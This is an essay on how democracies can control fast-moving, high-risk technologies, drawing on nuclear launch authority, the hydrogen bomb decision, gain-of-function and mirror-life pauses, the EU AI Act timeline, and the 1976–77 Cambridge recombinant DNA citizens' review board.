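Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered a new way for them to cause harm. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production. The 13-year delay was tolerable because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible.

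According to the article, public control is also likely to be difficult for technologies whose effects depend heavily on how people use them, and for loosely defined fields such as AI and synthetic biology. Each of these fields covers many different activities, so a law aimed at the whole field may restrict harmless work and miss the dangerous part. A single laboratory's experiment is therefore easier for the public to control than AI.

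### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as worsening the Collingridge dilemma. The two problems are different, though, because a parliament that could legislate in a day might still not know what to forbid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that a rule may be useless or even harmful by the time it takes effect, because the technology has changed the problem the rule was meant to solve.

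The European Union's AI Act shows how large the mismatch can be. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The last of these duties will start more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

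AI changed much faster. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. People could solve every puzzle, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. Those eight months were half as long as the 16-month postponement for software that screens job applicants.

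This comparison is limited because a puzzle score doesn't measure danger, and a law on hiring software doesn't need to change every time a model gets better at puzzles. The postponement was also a political choice. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it became law eight months later, so European institutions can act quickly when enough governments want them to.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One expert disagreed, arguing that regulation is meant to state values that new technologies must respect. A law against murder, for instance, doesn't need an amendment for every new poison. This is a good reply for familiar harms,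 but a law against murder works mainly by punishing people afterwards, which wouldn't help if a technology caused human extinction.

Most of the panel's experts wanted new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI but thought them much less likely than desirable. When asked to rank priorities, the experts put citizen participation last, behind technical measures such as testing advanced models for safety. Even people who want to include citizens can evidently put other priorities first under pressure. The panel was small, however, and included hardly anyone from industry.

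### How speed favours the executive

In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that speed also changes who holds power within a government. He explains that the founders of the United States wanted legislatures to be slow. They gave Congress two chambers and the president a veto partly so that legislators would have to consider different opinions before acting. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 70 that quick decisions in a legislature do harm more often than good. But he wanted a single president, because one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

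When technology and the economy change quickly, governments have to keep adjusting the rules, and the president can do this faster than Congress. Scheuerman's main example is constitutional change. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so one legislative chamber in each of 13 states can block it. In the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt complained that the country could no longer tolerate "twenty-year lags" and declined to seek an amendment for his welfare programmes. Much constitutional change has come through the courts instead. Judges can act faster, but they often present major changes as ordinary interpretation, which makes it harder for the public to notice and debate them.

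Making legislatures faster would not fully solve the problem. Scheuerman points out that legislatures deserve their special authority largely because they take time to hear many views, and they may lose that advantage if they hurry. They may also fill the law with detailed rules that soon go out of date. In *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), he argues that faster social change disrupts the timing that the whole separation of powers depends on.

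Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, replies that speed doesn't always make things harder to govern. Governments handle climate change and ageing populations badly even though both develop slowly. A state may, however, be able to regulate fast-moving investments within its borders. Saward also stresses that politicians help create the sense of urgency. A mayor may announce that she is acting immediately while she quietly consults people for weeks, or appear calm in public while rushing a decision through in private.

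When a leader says there is no time to consult the public, citizens have good reason to ask who set the deadline. A company that wants to launch a product before its rival has set its own deadline, while a leader facing an incoming missile has much less choice.

### Nuclear weapons as the extreme case

Van Buuren shows that the standard defence of letting one person decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, that there is no time to consult anyone else, is true only of some decisions. A leader who wants to retaliate before enemy missiles land may have only minutes, but one considering a first strike usually has much longer. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. That is enough time to consult a small group of legislators or judges, though a public debate might provoke the enemy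 to strike first.

Even for retaliation, the need for a single decision-maker depends on three assumptions. The first is that the state needs to be able to retaliate. Retaliation can't stop missiles already in flight. It could limit later attacks if the country survived the first one, but according to a 1954 British estimate, ten large hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy the United Kingdom. For a country that size, the main reason to prepare for retaliation is to deter an attack, and some strategists think the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to do that.

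The second assumption is that retaliation has to be immediate, but submarines should survive an attack and could fire days or weeks later. India has chosen to rely on delayed retaliation. The third is that the order has to come from an elected leader, who might die in the attack. Britain partly avoids this problem by giving its submarine captains sealed letters from the prime minister, but voters don't know what the letters say. Van Buuren finds it paradoxical that requiring an elected leader to decide leaves no time to involve anyone else, because the leader has to decide before the missiles land.

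Waiting for an actual explosion before launching would also make accidental war less likely, though a state that waited might lose its leaders and some of its weapons. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years on average, while a real attack comes once every 1,000 years. Only about one warning in 100 would be real, so a leader who launched after every warning would nearly always be starting a war by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

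Deterrence also makes it hard for voters to choose leaders who share their views on using nuclear weapons. Suppose most citizens want their country to have nuclear weapons to deter enemies, but never want it to use them. Saying so openly would make the threat less convincing. A candidate who agrees with them therefore has to sound like one who would launch, and voters can't tell the two apart.

Van Buuren separates the limits that come from the weapons themselves from those that come from choices about strategy:

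| Limit on democratic control | Source |
|---|---|
| One person decides whether to launch | Choice: the state wants fast and certain retaliation |
| Leaders hide whether they would really launch | Choice: the state thinks deterrence needs a convincing threat |
| Voters can't learn about costs, accidents and past decisions | Mostly choice: the state wants more certainty that its arsenal is safe and its threats are believed |
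| Citizens can't stop a nuclear war once it starts | Inherent: a few people can fight it within minutes |
| Voters and courts may be unable to punish those responsible | Inherent: the war may destroy the state |
| Most of the people in danger have no vote | Inherent while individual states control the weapons |

The fourth limit marks a change from earlier wars. A government fighting a conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can desert or go on strike, but it needs only a handful of people to fight a nuclear war. On the last limit, van Buuren adds in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that even if every American and Russian could vote on whether to fight a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have a say.

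Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully democratic, but that citizens could have much more control over them than they do now. If a state gave up rapid retaliation and deliberate ambiguity, its citizens could openly debate and decide in advance when, if ever, it should use nuclear weapons.

### Thermonuclear monarchy

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, thinks a country has to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she explains that the American Constitution put two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and enough citizens have to be willing to fight it. As an example of the second check, she attributes the South's defeat in the Civil War partly to the 250,000 soldiers who deserted. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, leaving what she calls a "thermonuclear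 monarchy", and she notes that Congress has not formally declared war since their invention. She wants Congress to take back its power over war, the country to restore the draft, and nuclear-armed states to dismantle their arsenals.

The history fits her argument less well than she suggests. Congress didn't declare war in Korea or Vietnam either, and American conscripts fought there for years with conventional weapons. Missile flight times can't explain why Congress left those wars largely to presidents. Its members may have wanted to avoid the blame. Conscription is also a weak check on war, since millions of conscripts died in the First World War before many of them refused to fight.

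Supporters of deterrence would add that nuclear weapons may have prevented another world war, though nobody can prove this. Van Buuren's findings suggest a more modest objection, that citizens can regain some control without first abolishing the weapons if much of the "monarchy" comes from strategic choices. Scarry could reply that one person could still start a war that nobody could stop.

Her evidence on secrecy is stronger. She lists nine times when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban Missile Crisis. It learned of the others 30 or 40 years later, too late for voters to hold those presidents to account. She suggests that presidents should report each year how often they have considered using nuclear weapons.

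### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Secrecy can exclude citizens even when there is plenty of time. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to debate in secret whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members who met that October opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. Six thought the United States should never build it, because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg,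 was abroad and had written that he reluctantly leaned towards going ahead.

The five commissioners then voted three to two to advise against the bomb. The military chiefs wanted it, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. President Truman asked for advice from the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The three met him on 31 January 1950 and recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal had serious doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes, and Truman announced the decision that day.

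The public learned about the debate by accident. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, complaining on television about scientists who wanted to share atomic secrets, revealed that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb. Newspapers picked up the story later that month. But citizens didn't know that the government's scientific advisers opposed the bomb, or why. Congress held no public vote on whether to build it before Truman decided.

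Oppenheimer's committee had recommended releasing enough information to explain to the public how destructive the hydrogen bomb would be and that it had no known peaceful use, while keeping secret how to set it off. The government didn't do this. A few months later the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the bomb by Hans Bethe, who maintained that he had used only public information.

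A more open debate about the hydrogen bomb might well have led to the same decision. Polls after the announcement found that most Americans approved, and Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb. But the government had time for such a debate. Five months passed between the Soviet test and Truman's decision, and nobody worked out a practical design until 1951.

In the 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk, Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler. He didn't think openness alone would fix this, because atomic energy also involved choices that most people would find hard to understand.

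### Three reasons for secrecy

Governments and companies can have three different reasons for keeping a technology secret. First, the information itself may be dangerous, like instructions for making a deadly virus. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Second, secrecy may give a strategic advantage, as when a navy hides its submarines. Third, it may serve a commercial interest, as when a company hides a manufacturing process from its competitors.

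In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep something secret only if it has justified the secrecy in an open process. Citizens must be able to debate what kinds of information officials may hide and why, though they don't need to see the information itself.

Secrecy about dangerous information can usually pass this test. Citizens can approve a rule against publishing virus recipes without reading the recipes, and can still learn how likely an accident is and how many people it could kill. The test is harder to pass when merely knowing that a weapon is possible would help people build it, because even debating the secret would then reveal much of it.

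Some strategic secrets are compatible with democratic control. Everyone can understand, for example, why a navy hides its submarines. But a government that admitted to hiding whether it would really launch its nuclear weapons would weaken its threat almost as much as if it admitted that it wouldn't. Van Buuren concludes that citizens can't properly control secrecy about nuclear bluffs. Strategic secrets should also end when they no longer give an advantage, but American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

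Commercial interest is the weakest reason for secrecy when other people's lives are at stake. A company may reasonably hide a process from its competitors, but that doesn't entitle it to hide the danger from the people it exposes. It can often protect its trade secrets by showing them to a regulator in confidence and publishing only the risk. The same question of what to disclose arises with AI models that companies use internally but have not released.

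Officials can use any of these reasons to hide their own mistakes. American officials denied nuclear accidents and greatly understated what the weapons cost. The United States also declared all information about nuclear weapons design "born secret", even when it came from public sources, so nobody could be sure what the rule covered. Secrecy about France's nuclear tests in Polynesia made it easier for the government to expose thousands of civilians to radiation, and those civilians could hardly object because they didn't know about the risk.

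## Deciding in advance, pausing and delegating

When events move too fast for the whole public to deliberate, its representatives can keep some control. They can decide in advance what must happen, pause the activity until they have decided, or let an agency act quickly on their behalf.

### Rules set in advance

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Regulators approved this rule years before the panic of March 2020, so nobody had to debate it while prices were falling. The exchanges applied it four times that month.

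A trigger like this needs a measurable condition, such as the fall in the index, and a named actor, here the exchanges. It also needs a default, an outcome that follows if nobody acts. The default matters especially in politics, because a divided legislature often does nothing.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to end the operation after 60 days. This default lets members of Congress stop a war by not voting for it. But in 2011 President Obama continued air operations over Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities". The resolution set a precise deadline but was vague about what triggered it, and the president could interpret that condition himself.

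American rules on research with dangerous pathogens had a similar weakness. Under a 2017 framework, funding agencies had to refer a proposal to the health department for extra review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. By January 2023 the department had reviewed only three proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies could interpret the wording subjectively and inconsistently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The department had no way to be sure that three was the right number, though it may have been if few scientists wanted to do such work.

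The policy that the United States Government issued in July 2026 is clearer about who must act and what happens by default. If at any point federally funded research may meet the definition of prohibited work, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to do so can lose federal funding for up to five years. The condition for halting is still hard to measure, though. Research has "the potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy gives no figure for that likelihood. Scientists also make the first judgment about their own work, and each year a review body may audit no more than 25 per cent of the statements in which researchers say that their work does not qualify.

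A parliament could write a stricter rule for the laboratory whose experiment might kill everyone. If independent reviewers put the risk above one in a million, the regulator would have to suspend the laboratory's licence that day, and only a vote in parliament could lift the suspension. The reviewers could still get the estimate wrong, but the laboratory could not decide what the rule meant.

Nobody can write a precise trigger for a danger nobody has imagined. An American funding pause in 2014 covered influenza, SARS and MERS, so it did not apply to research enhancing other viruses. The 2026 policy covers every pathogen, but this breadth makes its wording vague. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes its case-by-case review of borderline work because no list can cover everything that research will produce. The policy still mostly leaves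 out work done purely on computers, such as designing a new virus with software.

A legislature can combine the two approaches. A short list of measurable conditions could stop work automatically, while a broader standard could require only a quick review. If officials applied the broad standard too eagerly, researchers would lose a few weeks.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) suggest a more ambitious way to handle unforeseen cases. Richer formal models of people's values, including the reasons behind them, could let regulators respond quickly to new situations in ways that people could trace back to values they had already endorsed. For example, if a town had agreed to keep its river clean so that children could swim in it, a regulator could stop a new pollutant that no law mentioned. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still mostly theoretical.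 It would also help less when values conflict, because people can endorse both safety and new medicines without saying how much of one they would give up for the other.

### The halt on recombinant DNA

When nobody knows enough to write a good rule, people can stop the work until they do. Molecular biologists did this in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

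*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how, in July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce this request.

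In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, called for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people voted against the full set of recommendations, including James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the recommendations as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

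The halt lasted only seven months and covered a few types of experiment. Its organisers planned from the start to hold a meeting about how to end it. Any scientist who broke it would have risked their reputation and public funding. The scientists used the time to reduce the danger as well as to discuss it. Brenner promoted "biological containment", altering bacteria and viruses so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. At Asilomar, one group designed a safer virus overnight.

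It is less clear that the halt prevented any harm. Many of the banned experiments could have shown whether the danger was real, so the scientists had to write rules without the evidence they most needed. By 1977 researchers had largely dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could become a dangerous germ, but NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

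The halt was also not very democratic. The group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter, written partly by molecular biologists, that demanded public participation and a longer moratorium. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Lawyers at the meeting correctly warned that the public would insist on having a say. Politicians then drafted bills, opponents of the research went to court, and some towns, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question themselves.

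### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. It asked other researchers to pause voluntarily and allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials expected to take less than a year.

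The pause lasted more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017, the day the health department issued its new framework. NIH had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

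During the pause, the government's advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and held two symposia. But in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby said he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed to a flaw in one of the framework's tests, which required scientists to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. If the question is whether a particular flu strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty, so the work would always pass. The department then reviewed only three proposals in five years, so the long pause seems to have produced a fairly weak safeguard.

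A stronger policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended research that might be dangerous. The replacement arrived 441 days later and kept the suspension in force until agencies issued their own guidance and set up the new reviews.

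A government can end a pause on a fixed date or when someone meets a condition. A fixed date may arrive before anyone has made the work safer, and a condition lets officials prolong the pause just by being late, as happened in 2014 and 2025. A compulsory vote on a set date would at least make legislators answer for the delay.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Let *r* be the amount by which a delay reduces the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *B* the benefits people forgo by waiting. The delay is worth its cost if

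*r* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose a new treatment would save 50,000 lives a year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Two years of safety research would cut that risk to 1 in 50,000. That reduction of 8 in 100,000 would save 640,000 lives on average. The pause is worthwhile because this is more than the 100,000 lives the treatment would have saved in those two years.

If another two years of pause would cut the risk only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, the pause should end, because the extra time would save about 27,000 lives on average but lose another 100,000. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would use a larger *L* and might wait longer.

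Whether a pause passes the test depends on what people do during it. If nobody does safety research, the treatment will be just as dangerous when the pause ends. A pause can even raise the risk if the work moves elsewhere. If laboratories abroad took over the treatment with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone, the pause would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, or 800,000 deaths on average.

The American suspension of 2025 shows why the scope of a pause matters. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, found that the suspension stopped more than 40 research awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. A laboratory accident with tuberculosis could hardly threaten humanity, because the disease spreads fairly slowly and drugs can usually cure it. But it kills more than a million people a year. If the research would have led to a treatment that cut deaths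 by a tenth, each year of delay would eventually result in over 100,000 additional deaths. Most basic research leads to nothing so valuable, but even if the chance of such a treatment were only 1 per cent, the expected number of additional deaths would be over 1,000 for each year of delay.

The risks and benefits of research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic are harder to estimate. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad consensus that gain-of-function research of concern can be dangerous, but no broad agreement on how much it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. People who agree that the work is risky can therefore disagree about whether to pause it.

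### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and predators that eat ordinary bacteria might be unable to digest it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

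Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against trying, backed by a 299-page technical report. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group included people who had wanted to build mirror cells. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working towards one around 2018, but now think that research to develop mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

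People would lose little by delaying work on mirror organisms, so the case for stopping is strong. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs that last longer in the body, but chemists can make these without a living mirror organism. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, shared by the United Nations University, similarly distinguishes the two, rating the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Even if doing without mirror organisms for 30 years led to 30,000 deaths, reducing the chance of human extinction by 1 in 250,000 would save slightly more lives in expectation.

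Adamala and Glass propose no end date, so the halt could last forever. This is reasonable when the benefits are small and the loss could be permanent, though it would be a bad way to pause tuberculosis research. Researchers can also gather the evidence Adamala and Glass ask for without building the organism, for instance by studying how immune cells react to mirror molecules. This avoids part of the problem that the scientists at Asilomar faced.

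A trigger would work badly for mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They conclude that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists.

It is less obvious which step governments should forbid. Banning only the finished organism would let a laboratory do everything except the last step, but banning the earlier steps could block useful chemistry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare for stronger government action. It expects that rules on the technologies needed to make mirror bacteria will require more discussion.

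Enforcement is still weak. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Universities that take federal money must also report any dangerous research that others pay for. But the government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. For now, the main obstacle to a determined private laboratory is probably that nobody knows how to make a mirror cell.

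Rivals may be less of a problem than in an ordinary arms race, since a mirror bacterium could kill the people who made it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from being first. But Kalra and colleagues warn that some governments or scientists might reject the evidence, or think they could control the organism as a weapon. They therefore advise the United States to share risk assessments with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. This promise is sensible when nobody can gain from being first, but it would be much harder to persuade a government to make it about a technology that gave the first country to develop it a large advantage.

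### Letting an agency act quickly

A legislature can also pass a law that sets an agency's aims and limits, and leave individual decisions to the agency's staff. It can add a sunset clause, under which the agency's powers expire unless legislators renew them. It can require regular outside reviews and keep the power to override particular decisions.

Scientists' rules on recombinant DNA became flexible once an NIH advisory committee took over the recommendations from the Asilomar conference. The committee could revise them without waiting for Congress, which debated several bills on the subject but passed none. By February 1990 the committee had met 42 times. The arrangement was quick and adaptable, but decisions by elected legislators played little part in it.

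Under the American policy of 2026, the body that reviews borderline pathogen research should normally make its recommendations within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and publish an annual report on them. Its members will be officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, law enforcement and ethics, and no seats are reserved for ordinary citizens. The government encourages universities to put local residents on their own review committees, but doesn't require it.

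The White House has to review the policy at least every four years, but the policy has no sunset clause. Congress would also find the policy hard to override. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. If the president supported the decision, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to overcome the veto. But a later president could replace the whole policy by issuing an order, as happened to the previous policy.

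Legislators also can't correct decisions they don't know about. GAO found that the health department does not consistently publish how it weighs the risks of pathogen research or how many projects involve the more dangerous pathogens. GAO recommended that the department publish this information consistently, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

### When punishment comes too late

Delegation usually relies on holding officials to account afterwards. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the safety of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the model, investigators found the faults, and in 2020 Congress tightened the law. These steps made later passengers safer, though they came too late for the victims.

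If the laboratory's experiment caused human extinction, nobody would be left to dismiss or prosecute the official who had approved it, so the threat of punishment does nothing to encourage caution. People would survive under a permanent tyranny, but there would probably be no court that could hold the official responsible.

Accountability therefore has to come before the harm. One method is to punish people for breaking the procedure, whether or not anything goes wrong. The American policy does this by penalising scientists who fail to report dangerous work. Another method is to make an agency publish its reasons for granting a licence and wait, say, 60 days before the licence takes effect, so that a court or parliament can intervene.

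A legislature can also give an agency more power to stop work than to allow it, since the agency can always lift a mistaken halt. For example, the agency could suspend a licence on its own but need parliament's consent to grant one.

The American policy also lets officials ask for a fast, 30-day review if they think the benefits exceed the risks and the research is either needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security. Speed makes sense in an epidemic, when delaying a vaccine also kills people. The national security exception is more worrying, because officials can stretch the term and keep their reasons secret.

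### Minutes, months and years

If a decision has to be made in minutes, citizens can control it only through a rule set in advance. For example, a legislature could forbid a president to launch nuclear weapons based on a warning alone. Officers would need to know the rule beforehand to recognise and refuse an unlawful order.

When there are weeks or months to decide, an agency can halt the work while it examines the evidence. This is a good approach when a laboratory gets an unexpected and alarming result. But a few months is rarely long enough for a national debate, so the agency should not be able to make a permanent choice for everyone.

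When a danger is years away, as is probably true of mirror life, a moratorium can give the public time to decide. That time is useful only if governments start early. Kalra and colleagues recommend working on legislation, treaties and international talks in parallel because all three are slow.

A country could use all three methods for the same experiment. An alarming result would suspend the work that day, and an agency would have 90 days to investigate. Parliament would then have to vote on whether the work could resume. If parliament did not vote, work that could kill everyone would stay suspended, while research on a treatable disease such as tuberculosis would resume.

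## What citizens' panels have done with risky science

A moratorium gives people time to decide, but it doesn't settle who should decide. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a few of its residents much of the responsibility for deciding. Scientists had ended their self-imposed moratorium on recombinant DNA research the year before, and Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Harvard announced a public meeting about the building in the classified section of a local paper. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA.

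Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge learned of the plan from a newspaper that June and called two hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. On 7 July the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of four levels of laboratory security, while less restricted work continued. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days.

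### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. He chose residents with no stake in the research and explained why in a letter of 6 August (Sullivan 1976). He had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over everyone else. He also ruled out a board of scientists, since they were the people who disagreed and few of them had an open mind on the subject.

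Later accounts differ on how many people Sullivan chose. Cambridge Day (2026) gives seven, Spotts, in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, gives eight, and *A Controversy On Tape* gives nine. Sullivan named nine people in his letter, which settles the matter. Eight is probably the number of voting members, since Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, report that the first chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote to avoid a possible conflict of interest.

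The panel had four women and four men. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired it. The others were a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run an environmental policy programme at Tufts University. None of them did biological research, but they weren't a cross-section of the city, since two had held elected office and three worked in health care.

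Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask to see laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. The board worked like a jury. Over about four months, its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from federal health officials to laboratory technicians.

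Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a demanding standard but one that scientists could hope to meet. Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that Vellucci wanted a "100 per cent guarantee", which nobody could have given him. Krimsky later wrote that many assurances of safety rested on theory and analogy, with little hard data.

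The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead if laboratories took more precautions than NIH required. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned its main recommendations into law:

- P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, a standard called EK2.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its staff, and put at least one outside resident on its own safety committee.
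- Researchers had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that had escaped into laboratory workers.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2.

The council passed the ordinance by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. Vellucci had first tried to ban the research completely. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the proposals through, thought the city couldn't really stop the research. If scientists had to leave their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

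Scientists on both sides praised the board. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said that the board had educated itself very successfully and shown sober judgment. Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. According to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*, Meselson's one reservation was that EK2 bacteria in a P3 laboratory would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble.

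The board had a fairly easy case in two respects. Waiting delayed only MIT, which had finished its laboratories in late December and lost a few weeks; Harvard's laboratory wouldn't be ready until about June 1977 anyway. The board also reached much the same answer as NIH, and recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis since. Cambridge is therefore good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute and reach a decision that both sides respect. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous project that most experts favoured, because the board never faced one.

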